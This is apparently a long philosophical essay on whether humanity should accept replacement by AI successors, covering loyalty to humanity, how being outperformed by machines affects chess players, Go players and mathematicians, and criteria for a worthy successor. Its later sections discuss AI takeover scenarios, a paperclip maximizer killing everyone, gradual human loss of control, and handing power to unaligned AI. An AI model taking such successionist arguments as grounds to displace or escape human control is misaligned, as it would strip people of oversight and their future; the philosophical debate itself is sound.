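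Pugh and colleagues then put a normal human in one room and the alien in the other. Here it seems permissible to save the human. They suggest that humans have a special relationship with one another because they share a history of developing language, reasoning and the other abilities that make them persons. A loyalty based on this history would be weak, and it would apply only after people had done what they owed to every person, human or not. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, whom Pugh and colleagues quote, thinks that even if belonging to the same species mattered, it would justify doing only "marginally more" for humans.

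Even a weak loyalty to humanity may justify declining to be replaced. The alien in the fire exists and has a claim to be saved, but machines that nobody has built have no such claim. The reason to step aside for them is the well-being they would add, and most people think they may pass up chances to increase total well-being for ordinary reasons, as couples do when they decide that two children are enough. Shiller would call the attachment to humanity a bias, and he could add that the couple forgo one happy life while humanity would forgo billions. That is a fair reply if we have a duty to produce as much well-being as possible. If we don't, it isn't wrong to prefer a human future.

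Savulescu also asks what humans would owe to beings far above them. If a being's moral status depends on its abilities, it may seem that beings with greater abilities would have higher status, and that humans would have to give way to them as pigs do to humans. Robert Nozick made a similar argument against people who justify eating meat by saying they are cleverer than animals, since the same reasoning would let cleverer visitors eat them. Williams noticed that a meat-eater can avoid this conclusion by caring about whether an animal's understanding reaches a certain level, rather than how far it falls below his own. If every being above that level counts equally, humans would owe a superior machine what they owe each other, which is a great deal but does not include giving up their homes to anyone more gifted.

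### Keeping a good thing

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a reason for keeping humanity that does not depend on humans being better than their possible successors. In an essay published posthumously in 2011, he defended a bias "in favour of retaining what is of value", even when people could replace it with something more valuable.

Pugh and colleagues illustrate Cohen's view with the Great Pyramid of Giza. Suppose engineers could build a more beautiful pyramid, but only by demolishing the old one and using its site. On Cohen's view, the old pyramid's value gives people a reason to keep it, not just to ensure that an equally valuable pyramid exists somewhere. He calls this particular valuing. Personal valuing depends on a relationship to the owner. A family may keep a shaky dining table because a grandfather built it, even though nobody else would pay for it.

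Cohen thinks people have both kinds of reason to keep humanity, because humans are valuable creatures and because "they are us". He would not even want to use genetics to remove all our bad features, such as envy, because they belong to the package that people cherish.

Readers may suspect that Cohen simply likes what he is used to. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for this kind of bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad to make people either cleverer or less clever should explain why the present level is best. Cohen can answer that he never said it was, just as a man can refuse to exchange his old dog for a healthier puppy without believing that his dog is the best possible one.

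Cohen's view also applies to a gentle replacement, which a person-affecting view gives little reason to oppose. For Cohen, people can have reason to keep humanity as an existing whole, which can outlast its members as a wood can survive for a thousand years although every tree in it dies. But he accepts that a large enough gain can justify a replacement, though people should still mourn what they lost. The perpetual utopia that Shiller hopes for might be a large enough gain. Cohen's view gives a stronger objection to replacing people for a modest improvement, or when there was room to build the machines elsewhere.

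Humanity also changes. Samuel points out that farming reshaped human jaws and that nobody can expect people to look the same in a thousand or a million years. But people can be loyal to something that changes. Those who love English don't usually want to go back to Chaucer's spelling, yet they would be sorry if everyone gave up English for a more efficient language. Such loyalty doesn't rule out altering people. Pugh and colleagues think it even supports extending life, because ageing destroys abilities that people value.

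### The forest again

Laine's walker refused to exchange a forest for plastic plants. Cohen's point that no list of a forest's good properties is complete explains the refusal better than Laine's own account does. The reader who thought plastic made the case too easy described the forest he had in mind instead, with redwood-sized trees that had natural handholds, walkways between them, peaches, walnuts, fireflies, and bears that never attacked people. He would not replace every forest with it, because variety is valuable too.

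A follower of Cohen could agree that this forest is better in every respect and still want it planted somewhere else. The walker loves a particular wood, so another with all the same properties would not replace it.

The same reader observes that the woods Americans love today are what loggers left behind. Loggers have cut down 96 per cent of the old-growth redwoods on the West Coast, less than 1 per cent of the original eastern forest remains, and a fungus has nearly wiped out the American chestnut. The reader asks why the walker, if he regrets these losses, would object to a change that brought the great forests back.

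Cohen need not object to restoring the chestnut, which would bring back something valuable. The history is more awkward for him in another way, because his principle protects whatever has survived. If machines did replace humanity, they could cite it as a reason to keep things as they then were. That would be a good argument by then, but it would not have justified the replacement, just as loving today's woods doesn't justify the logging.

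Laine recommends a kind of territoriality in place of proofs about value. He thinks people may protect their part of the universe and have goals just because they are theirs, without justifying them in objective language. He counts Nina Panickssery, who argues against successionism on X and Substack, as an ally. The reader replied that the founders of AI companies could be just as territorial about their businesses, and that an AI could be territorial about the whole universe.

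A rule that lets everyone defend their own home does not let anyone seize the street, so the AI in this example would break it. But the reader had expected this answer, and pointed out that people might lose control gradually without anyone violating their property. Territoriality is not much help there, just as a shopkeeper's right to keep out burglars does not stop customers from buying elsewhere.

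Another of the reader's examples is harder for loyalists. Fifty years from now, someone might know an AI that is compassionate, poetic and wise, and decide, out of affection rather than by a formula, to let it continue as his descendant instead of having children. The reader asks why people should not take the machines' side now if they might sensibly feel that way later. One answer is that expecting to form an attachment is not yet a reason to act on it, just as a single man may expect to love his future wife but has no reason yet to leave his savings to a woman he has not met.

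### Scheffler and the people who come after

Pugh and colleagues report that the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler is sceptical about whether partiality for humanity makes sense. But in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler gave a different reason to care whether humanity continues, which is that much of what people now value depends on it.

Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He also borrows the plot of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile. In that case nobody dies early, and nobody loses a child, because no children are left. Scheffler expects that most people would still be deeply distressed, and that many activities would seem pointless to them, such as looking for a cure for cancer that might take fifty years. He suspects that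 even music, scholarship and good food would lose some of their appeal.

People keep working even though they know they will die. If they could not keep working without the prospect of later generations, then in some ways the survival of strangers matters more to them than their own.

Scheffler is guessing about how people would react. Susan Wolf, who replied to him in the same book, thought that many might recover from the shock because they would still have one another to look after. Another difficulty is that humanity will die out eventually, and this rarely troubles anyone. Scheffler discusses a scene in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* in which a boy stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding. Audiences laugh, and Scheffler admits that there is something puzzling about this. People's projects seem to need a future of generations or centuries, not billions of years. If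 so, his argument gives people a strong reason to fear replacement in the near future but a much weaker reason to mind it in the distant future.

### Could artificial heirs be enough?

Suppose the infertile people in James's novel learned to build conscious machines and raised them at home. The cancer researcher would be no better off, because her work was for people with bodies like hers. A composer might be greatly relieved, since there would again be somebody to hear his quartets. So might a woman who has spent her life recording a dying language, if one of the machines loved it enough to speak it. Scheffler's argument requires heirs who can care about what people have cared about, but it does not seem to require that they be human in every case.

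That condition is still hard to meet. Unconscious machines could play the quartets for ever without anyone hearing them. Conscious ones might find human music dull, and could perhaps redesign themselves never to tire of other things. Human grandchildren also neglect their grandparents' projects, but they start out with similar ears, hands and fears, so a lullaby or a funeral usually means something to them. The comfort would also have to come while the last humans were alive, and a composer who could not tell whether the machines felt anything would get little from the thought of playing to them.

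Even artificial heirs who met every condition would only make up for a misfortune. A couple who cannot have children may find complete happiness with an adopted son, but this gives no other couple a reason to become infertile. Similarly, if artificial heirs could console people for the end of humanity, that would be a good reason to have them ready in case of disaster, but not to cause one.

### What loyalty cannot excuse

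A mother may save her own son from a river before she helps another child, but she may not take the other child's kidney because her son needs one. Loyalty affects who gets people's time, money and affection, but people can still wrong those to whom they feel less loyal. If a machine could suffer, loyalty to humanity would be no reason to ignore its suffering, and ignoring it for that reason would be speciesism in Tegmark's sense.

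Williams would agree about animal suffering. He thought that concern for other animals was part of a humane outlook, and that opponents of speciesism were often right to object to particular ways people treat animals. Grau, who defends Williams, finds the moral case against factory farming "utterly convincing". He holds only that being human can matter, and leaves open when and how much.

Loyalty also cannot decide whether a machine suffers. That is a question of fact, and people have a record of answering such questions to suit themselves. Well into the 1980s, some surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they believed that babies hardly felt pain. The surgeons presumably felt loyalty to their human patients, but it did not prevent this mistake.

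Cohen's bias would also protect conscious machines, once they existed. If a valuable thing gives people a reason to keep it, an owner couldn't justify deleting an existing mind just because a slightly better model was available. Anyone who uses Cohen to defend humanity against replacement by machines would have to extend that defense to conscious machines facing replacement by newer ones.

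## What being outperformed takes from people, and what it leaves

Loyalty to humanity may be a reason to refuse replacement, but machines could still do people's work better. Suppose people stay alive and in charge, and can switch off any machine they like, but are worse than machines at most of the things they value doing. Whether they should welcome this depends on what they got from doing those things themselves.

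### Four goods in one piece of work

Amina, a country doctor, is trying to find out why the children in one valley keep falling ill. After months of wrong guesses, she traces the illness to lead in an old water tank. The result is valuable because the children recover. Working it out is also an achievement for Amina. She was needed, because nobody else in the district would have found the tank. And she has gained standing, because other doctors now think she is the best diagnostician in the region.

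A program that finds the tank in an afternoon improves the result, because the children recover sooner, but it puts Amina's other three goods at risk. She may regret that, but she could hardly justify delaying the children's recovery so that she could finish guessing. Most of the people who benefit from a result did not produce it, so patients and passengers have good reason to welcome machines that outperform doctors and pilots, though it is harder to say what happens to the doctors and pilots.

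### Why achievement is worth having

The philosopher Gwen Bradford, in *Achievement* (2015), says an achievement consists of a difficult process that competently causes some product. A process is difficult if it takes a lot of effort, and it causes the product competently if the person understands well enough what she is doing, which excludes lucky accidents. Bradford thinks achievements are valuable mainly because they exercise the will and the power of reason, and that using these abilities to the full is good in itself. An achievement can therefore be valuable even if its product is worthless. Climbing a mountain, for example, can be a great achievement even if being at the top is of no use to anyone.

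On this account, being outperformed takes nothing from a person who still makes the effort. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* quotes the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin, who said of proofs found by AI that airdropping someone on the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it. People still climb mountains even though helicopters can reach a summit faster than any climber.

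Danaher and Nyholm, in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), are more worried, because most people have to find their achievements at work. They open with the program AlphaGo beating a human champion at the board game Go, and quote the reaction that "we might be losing more than what we might be gaining". They think the size of an achievement depends on the value of the output, how much the person contributed to it, how much effort or sacrifice it took, and whether she did it voluntarily. Automation can raise the output while reducing the person's part in it. A worker who watches a screen while a machine does everything difficult has not achieved much, however good the product is. They call this an "achievement gap", the counterpart of the "responsibility gap" that arises when a machine does harm and no human deserves the blame.

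They are probably right that such gaps will appear, but that doesn't mean there will be fewer achievements overall. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) writes that language models have helped him finally start working on ideas that looked interesting and that he had for years been noting down "for later". He asks two or three models to find the mistakes in a promising argument and then reads it critically himself. Using the models takes away some of the effort, but it also removes the main reason he wasn't attempting the work at all.

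Bradford's view also has a problem when other people depend on the result. Rowing a lifeboat through a storm to save twelve sailors is a magnificent achievement. But if a helicopter could reach them faster, the crew can't insist on rowing for the sake of the achievement, because the sailors might drown. For the same reason, a surgeon should let a machine operate if it loses fewer patients. So people remain free to do things the hard way mostly where little depends on how well they do them, as in climbing or chess. Doctors and rescuers may lose the achievements they were proudest of.

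### Living on games

Bernard Suits thought the best life would consist of the first kind of achievement. In his book *The Grasshopper* (1978), the insect from Aesop's fable, who plays all summer and starves in the winter, is a philosopher who defends his way of life. Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but she accepts rules that forbid carrying it there, the easiest way, because she wants the activity that the rules make possible.

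The Grasshopper then imagines a Utopia in which machines supply whatever people think of, computers hold all scientific knowledge, and nobody has emotional troubles, so people no longer need to do anything they once had to do. One inhabitant who wants to build houses still can, but because he could have a house at once by wishing for it, his carpentry is now a game. Suits concludes that game-playing is the ideal of human existence, because it is what people would still have reason to do if they had solved all their problems.

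People who spend their lives playing games can still achieve things, but they are no longer needed. Suits saw that people might not accept this, and near the end of the book the Grasshopper has a vision of how his Utopia falls. Some of its people decide that a life of games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that houses made by hand are better than houses made by computers, and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again. Eventually they pass laws against the machines.

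Nick Bostrom considers a similar world in *Deep Utopia* (2024) and distinguishes two depths of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, nobody needs people's paid work, but people still have to exercise, study and bring up their children. In deep redundancy, they don't need to do these things either. A drug could keep them as fit as running would, a change to the brain could teach them Greek, and a robot might be a better parent than they are.

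Bostrom thinks a good deal would survive even this. People could still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities they enjoy for their own sake. They could adopt artificial purposes, as Suits's golfer does, or give purposes to each other. If a woman wants her brother to write the song for her wedding himself, a machine's song would not be what she asked for. Contests for rank could also continue, since even perfect technology can't put everyone in first place. But people would be needed only in a thin sense, because others had chosen to want something that only a particular person can give.

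### Chess and Go after the machines won

Suits and Bostrom wrote about imagined worlds, but chess players have lived with superior machines for almost thirty years. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by three and a half games to two and a half. Today a free program on a phone can beat any human.

People kept playing chess after computers surpassed them. Chess.com, the largest website for playing it, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. Many of them joined because of the pandemic and a popular television series about a chess prodigy, so the figure isn't evidence that computers were good for chess. It does show that people will take up a game at which they can never be the best. They also watch other people play, although programs play better games against each other. Players care a great deal about who chose the moves. In 2019 officials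 at a tournament in Strasbourg caught a grandmaster with a phone in the toilet, and the international federation later took away his title.

Chess players have lost some of these goods and kept others. Their achievements are intact, and so is their standing among humans, because tournaments exclude machines. But nobody needs a grandmaster any more to find the best move. For a time, people seemed to have a new role working with programs. In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of humans and machines, in a field that included grandmasters. Programs have since improved so much that a human partner now adds little.

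Go shows more clearly what a person can lose by being surpassed. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36, explaining that even if he became the number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also quarrelled with the Korean players' association, so the machine may not have been his only reason. But he said in a later interview that he could no longer enjoy the game. He still outranked nearly every human and could have gone on winning prizes. But he had lost the belief that the best human play was the best play there was, and no tournament rule could restore it.

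Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made from 1950 to 2021. The researchers used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the moves the program would have chosen instead, generating 58 billion alternative patterns of play. They rated a decision as better the closer the player's chance of winning came to the program's. After the programs arrived, players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these novel moves became associated with better decisions.

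The study compares one period with another and has no group of professionals without access to the programs, so Shin and colleagues say only that AI "may have" prompted the change. Players probably copied some of the new moves from programs, since a move that programs make every day counts as new the first time a person plays it. A later study supports both the main finding and the suspicion of copying. Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, examined 749,190 professional moves from around the time a strong Go program became publicly available. After its release, players made fewer and smaller errors, especially early in the game, and agreed with the program more often. Younger players improved the most.

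These studies measure how well people play, not whether they enjoy it or find it worthwhile. Still, they are evidence against the fear that people will stop trying once they cannot win. Professionals learned from the machine that had beaten them and, at least by the machine's standard, played better than their predecessors had.

### Mathematicians in 2026

A chess move has no value outside the game, so nobody loses anything when tournaments exclude machines. Mathematics is a harder case, because people do it partly for the pleasure of solving problems and partly because the results matter. In 2026 mathematicians experienced being outperformed by machines both at solving problems and at producing results that matter.

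In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim about points in a plane that had been open since 1946. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing liquids and gases always have well-behaved solutions. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours. On 20 November a mathematician at Anthropic claimed that he and the model Claude had solved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* reports that the solution is roughly 250,000 pages long and that nobody has yet been able to check it. Reading it at ten pages a day would take 68 years. OpenAI has had to retract some of the 722 papers it released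 in October.

If the proofs are correct, the world has the results, but many mathematicians say a proof nobody understands is not what they wanted. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a letter calling problem-solving "only a tool and proxy for achieving the primary goal of conceptual understanding". Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes their fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster "could destroy fertile ground". More than 7,000 people signed the letter within a week. Terence Tao, one of the 25, went further in an October lecture. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports his view that any more "blind optimization of problem-solving" would now do the subject lasting damage.

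The medallists are alarmed that a machine has taken over even a mere tool because they think people come to understand mathematics by struggling with problems, which takes time and other people. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, gives an example in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026). At about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, beginning with the case of cubes. He wrote down the gaps between successive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61) and the gaps between those gaps (12, 18, 24), which go up by 6 each time. He found that something similar happens with every higher power. He got nowhere with the theorem, but when a teacher explained such sequences years later, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise.

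Leonhard Euler had proved the case of cubes more than two hundred years earlier, so the boy had already been outperformed. This did him no harm because he didn't know about it. A child with a phone can now get the proof in seconds, so she has to decide not to ask for it if she wants to find it herself. She can still do so, but the achievement has become a little more like one in golf, where players accept a difficulty they could avoid.

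Gowers disagrees with the letter about why people do mathematics. He describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who want to understand so that they can solve problems, and counts himself among those whose temperament the letter seems to treat as wrong. If the medallists are right about everyone, machines have taken over only a means to understanding, but a mathematician who lived for solving problems has lost the goal itself. Gowers reports that his research group in Cambridge has also lost one of its main motivations. The group was studying how humans find proofs in order to teach computers to do it, and language models learned without that help. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* adds that a model twice solved, at its first attempt, a problem on which he had spent considerable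 time, and that he found this "not particularly pleasant".

Several people have proposed new roles for mathematicians. The Decoder quotes Abhishek Saha, a professor in London, who got through weeks of routine work in a day with a model and wrote on X that he was increasingly a "conductor" instead of the whole orchestra. Andrew Ng, a doctoral student in Bonn, opposes any use of language models, but proposes in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* (2026) that if machines prove theorems, a mathematician should be someone who works on human understanding of mathematics and gets credit for it. The professor who wrote CNA's commentary calls the new task "digesting" what machines produce. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will age badly. He points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of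 AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb, and that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret a machine's work.

There is some evidence for this. Within a week of the unit distance result, human researchers had adapted its main technique and disproved another major conjecture. But mathematicians may not have such work for long. In chess, grandmasters were useful partners for programs only until the programs got better, and nothing obvious prevents a model from learning to explain its proofs more clearly than a professor can. If that happens, nobody will need mathematicians to explain things either. They could still understand mathematics themselves, which no machine can do for them, but that understanding would benefit them without being a service others need to pay for.

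Standing has been the most fragile of the four goods, because mathematicians have long given credit to whoever proves a theorem first. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes how this went wrong with a theorem of his own. He announced it in a remark at the bottom of a slide just as he was leaving research, and hoped some young mathematician would write out the proof. Nobody had a reason to, since he had already claimed the credit. A company that announces hundreds of theorems may discourage people from working on them in the same way.

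The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* of June 2026, which the International Mathematical Union endorses, seeks rules that keep credit and responsibility with humans. It argues that AI may obscure the human labour behind a result but doesn't replace it. It is right that models learn from published mathematics, but a rule about credit can't make a young researcher the first to prove something, and the declaration itself expects students and people early in their careers to suffer most. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a professor in Bengaluru, told The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes" and that young researchers had had little time to adapt. Gowers and Tao keep the reputations they made before these models existed, but a third-year doctoral student may learn from a press release that a model has already answered her question.

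The Hindustan Times article suggests that this may be another panic like the earlier ones over ballpoint pens and electronic calculators, after which mathematicians did the same work faster. The comparison is weak, because calculators took over sums that mathematicians had never been proud of, whereas the new models do the kind of work that wins them medals. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports a better question, which Tao put to an international congress in July. He asked his audience to assume that AI will soon succeed at a reasonable share of mathematical tasks, and then to say why people do mathematics at all. Chess players never had to answer the equivalent question, because the public pays to watch them play. Few people will pay to watch someone solve a problem that has already been solved. The unhappy citizens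 of Suits's Utopia were doing roughly that kind of work.

### Worth that does not depend on performance

Another response is that people's value never depended on what they could do. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, makes a secular version of this claim in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), which attacks the word "superhuman". At a conference in 2023, she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". She accepts that machines can exceed people in speed and accuracy, but objects that this doesn't make them more than human. People who confuse the two, she argues, learn to think of themselves as slow machines, which is close to what Anders called Promethean shame.

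When engineers call a program "superhuman at Go", they mean that it beats every human at Go, not that it is a better being. But people easily forget this narrower meaning. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and a reader can slip from that definition into thinking that humans exist to do economically valuable work.

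Vallor also assumes that today's systems feel nothing, and a conscious machine would undermine that part of her case. The rest does not depend on how well machines perform. Since she wrote, they have gone from holding conversations to producing claimed solutions to Millennium problems, but a proof of the Navier-Stokes problem would not make anyone's friendships or conscience less valuable.

Pope Leo XIV gives the claim a religious basis in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026). Catholics believe that God created human beings in his own image, with a dignity that no one can earn or lose. A Vatican note on AI from January 2025, *Antiqua et Nova*, had already concluded from this that a person's worth does not depend on skills, achievements or success. It follows that a newborn baby, a man with dementia and a Fields medallist have the same worth, and that a machine that outperforms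 the medallist does not reduce it.

Readers who do not share the Pope's faith can accept much of this, since most people already believe that a man with dementia matters as much as his doctor. If worth depended on performance, he would have lost most of his even if computers did not exist. So machines that outperform everyone give no new reason to think that people matter less, but they do threaten the self-respect of people who base it on their talents.

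Amina might object that dignity does not pay wages. She still has the dignity she had before the program arrived, but she has lost her salary and the waiting room full of people who wanted her help. The objection is sound, and Catholic teaching has never denied it. Leo XIV chose his name partly in honour of Leo XIII, who demanded in *Rerum Novarum* (1891) that employers pay workers enough to live on. In that tradition, dignity is a reason others must ensure that a person has a living, not a substitute for one. If machines produce more than people did, there will be more to share, and people can decide to share it if they still control the machines.

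A role is much harder to share out than money. In 1933 Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published a study of Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed, leaving most families without work. The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. They borrowed about half as many books from the library, even though it had stopped charging, and men stood about in the street for hours. The families were also very poor, so the study can't separate the effects of losing work from those of losing wages.

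A more recent study, *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014), comes closer to separating them. It followed people in a long-running German household survey as they retired. Those who had been unemployed became noticeably more satisfied with their lives, although their days hardly changed. On average, satisfaction stayed the same among those who had been working. The unemployed seem to have suffered partly because they weren't doing what others expected of people their age, and retirement ended that expectation.

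If that is right, some of the misery of being useless comes from being useless while other people are not. That misery might lessen if machines outperformed everyone, because nobody would then fall short of the norm. But the study gives little idea of how a twenty-year-old who has never had a job would feel, because retired people can usually look back on decades when somebody needed them.

People also need each other for reasons unrelated to who performs best. A girl in a school play looks for her grandfather in the audience, and if he is missing, a stranger who claps better will not console her. People's partiality to their own also makes them hard to replace in each other's lives, at least until someone prefers the company of a machine. Parents who have just learned what is wrong with their child may want to hear it from Amina, who has known the family for years, even though the program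 found the lead. Amina would be needed again, for something she has always done but never thought of as her main work. She could live on it only if someone decided to pay her for it.

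## What would make a successor worth having, and whether anyone could tell

Parents can judge Amina's program by whether their children recover. Someone who wants to hand the whole future to machines has to judge those machines in advance. Most people who would accept succession would do so only if the machines met certain standards. Some ask only that the machines be conscious, while others also want them to care about art, philosophy or doing what is right.

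### Consciousness and new powers

At a gathering in San Francisco in June 2025, Daniel Faggella said a worthy successor must have two traits, consciousness and "autopoiesis". Biologists use the second word for the way a living cell keeps producing its own parts. Faggella uses it for a being's ability to keep remaking itself and gain new powers and new kinds of experience.

Faggella calls the whole set of powers that help a thing persist "potentia". He takes the term from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who thought that everything strives to persist. Examples include a beetle's shell, a bat's echolocation and human speech. Faggella sees the history of life as the growth of this set. Music and friendship did not exist until there were creatures capable of them, so he thinks most of what is valuable may still be undiscovered. He also thinks humans may be as badly equipped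 to discover it as sea snails were to discover music.

This is a good reason to want minds that can explore, but torture and despair also didn't exist until there were creatures capable of them. A being with growing powers might discover new kinds of suffering as easily as new joys, and neither of Faggella's two traits requires it to be kind. The traits might also conflict. If experiences turned out to be an inefficient way to process information, a being that remade itself to persist might remove them. Faggella doesn't welcome every successor, though. In Nonzero's *AI After Us* (2026), he and the journalist Robert Wright also discuss which kinds of succession to avoid.

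The British astronomer Martin Rees thinks a successor's worth depends entirely on whether it is conscious. In *On the Future* (2018), he wrote that a future of machines without experiences would seem bleak, but that he saw no reason not to welcome the dominance of conscious machines. Faggella later interviewed him for an episode of the podcast The Trajectory, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. According to Faggella's summary, Rees thinks the real tragedy would be to waste the chance of a far more diverse future, not to lose our species.

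That hope for diversity is already a hope for more than consciousness. A night watchman staring at an empty car park is conscious. A galaxy of minds that did nothing else would therefore meet the condition in the episode's title, but few people would step aside for them.

### What else should survive

Scott Alexander's essay for Astral Codex Ten has a longer list. He begins with two stories. In one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember humans fondly, quarrel about politics and make art as incomprehensible to us as *Ulysses* would be to a caveman. In the other, a "paperclip maximizer", an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. This AI has no experiences, and it destroys every record of human history to use the atoms. Alexander expects something in between, and his list describes what would make him call the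 result "basically fine" instead of catastrophic.

Besides consciousness, he wants the successors to be distinct individuals. Millions of copies of the same language model already run at once, but he isn't sure whether a society of them would be more like a nation or a hive mind. They are also hard to count. In Harvard Gazette's *Is there a philosopher in the house?* (2026), Jackson Kernion, who leads the human feedback programme at Anthropic, describes language models as "born anew in every context window", the stretch of text a model can take in at one time. If each conversation is an individual, millions of them begin and end in a busy afternoon, but if the model is the individual, there is only one.

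Alexander also wants art, science, philosophy and curiosity to continue. He thinks an AI with almost any goal would keep some of these, since even one built only to make paperclips would need physics. Music and art are less secure, because music may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work and art may come from people's wish to impress each other. An AI optimized only for a single goal might lose both.

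Alexander is confident that people won't merge with the machines by default, though they might hope to secure all this that way. Surgeons could have implanted guns in people's arms long ago, but nobody wanted them to. Connecting a brain to a calculator is not much better than holding the calculator. A real merger would rewire so much that it is unclear whether the brain would still be yours. The human part of a merged mind would also soon add nothing, just as human partners stopped being useful to chess programs.

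### Is value fragile?

Even a successor with nearly everything on Alexander's list might be worth almost nothing, according to an argument the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made in "Value is Fragile" (2009). He imagines a mind with almost all human values except boredom. It would work out the best possible experience and repeat it until the end of time. Another mind knows which feelings people enjoy, but not that the feelings should be about something real. It would feel that it had made a great discovery or found the perfect lover, without discovering anything or loving anyone. Yudkowsky later compared this to dialling a telephone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't connect you to somebody who is 90 per cent like your friend.

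Whether he is right depends on how the parts of a good future combine. Suppose there are ten ingredients, each scored from 0 to 1. If the value of the future is the average of the scores, a successor that scores 1 on nine ingredients and 0 on the tenth still achieves 90 per cent of the possible value. If the value is their product, the same successor achieves nothing, and one that scores 0.9 on every ingredient achieves only about 35 per cent. Consciousness probably multiplies the value of other ingredients, since art and friendship seem to lose most of their worth if nobody experiences them. Music seems more like an ingredient that adds to the total, since many people have no ear for it and live good lives.

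Yudkowsky concluded that a future without detailed and reliable inheritance from human values would contain almost nothing of worth. In his 2024 essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, examined how much distrust this justifies. He takes the danger seriously. Being gentle towards a strange creature doesn't guarantee that it will be gentle in return, and an early essay discusses the example of Timothy Treadwell, who loved Alaskan grizzly bears and lived among them for thirteen summers until one killed and ate him.

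But Carlsmith notices that the argument for fragility also applies to humans. It relies on the idea that a small error in an agent's values becomes enormous when the agent is powerful enough to pursue them to the limit. People's values also differ, and each person might reach different conclusions after thinking for a thousand years. If small differences really ruin everything, a future run by your neighbour should be nearly worthless too. A believer in fragility can reply that humans share enough psychology to agree in the end, but that is a guess that needs evidence. Anyone who would trust the neighbour anyway has to accept that some differences are tolerable, and then some machines might also fall within the tolerable range.

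Carlsmith adds that people usually deal with strangers by relying on property, fairness, tolerance and keeping promises, rather than by checking that their values match. These norms allow a monk and a casino owner to live in the same town. A successor that respected them could be a good neighbour even if its projects seemed pointless to us. However, these norms work partly because neither the monk nor the casino owner can overpower the whole town.

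Good values may also be rare without being hard to produce. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the vast majority of outcomes an AI might bring about are incompatible with human survival. The post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* grants that this argument has some force, but denies that it justifies their confidence. Developers might first build agents that resemble the most trustworthy and competent people alive, then put them to work on the remaining problems of controlling AI. Similarly, most arrangements of bricks are not houses, but builders can make houses because they don't arrange bricks at random. The analogy favours the optimists only if developers, like builders, can tell whether they have built what they intended.

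### Christiano's good successor

The AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to define how good a successor would have to be in "When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?" (2018). In his usage, an aligned AI tries to do what its operators want, so handing it power doesn't really give up control. He asks which unaligned AIs would be acceptable, and calls an AI a good successor if giving it control of the world would be better than accepting a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI.

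If a future with aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth nothing, a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of the first and a 10 per cent chance of the second is worth 90. A successor is therefore better than the gamble only if its future is worth more than 90. Christiano guessed that letting an unaligned AI flourish on its own terms would recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing to align it, though he thought further reflection could move this figure to zero or above 90 per cent. On that guess, the average unaligned AI falls far short of 90, but some might still exceed it.

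Christiano warns against confusing two properties of an AI. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a later discussion of his post, calls them moral patienthood (or moral status) and moral desirability. An AI is morally desirable if the world goes well when it gets what it wants. A spoiled prince has moral status, since it is wrong to hurt him, but crowning him may be a disaster. Christiano worries that compassionate people will argue enthusiastically for caring about an AI's welfare and end up arguing that we should be happy with whatever it does.

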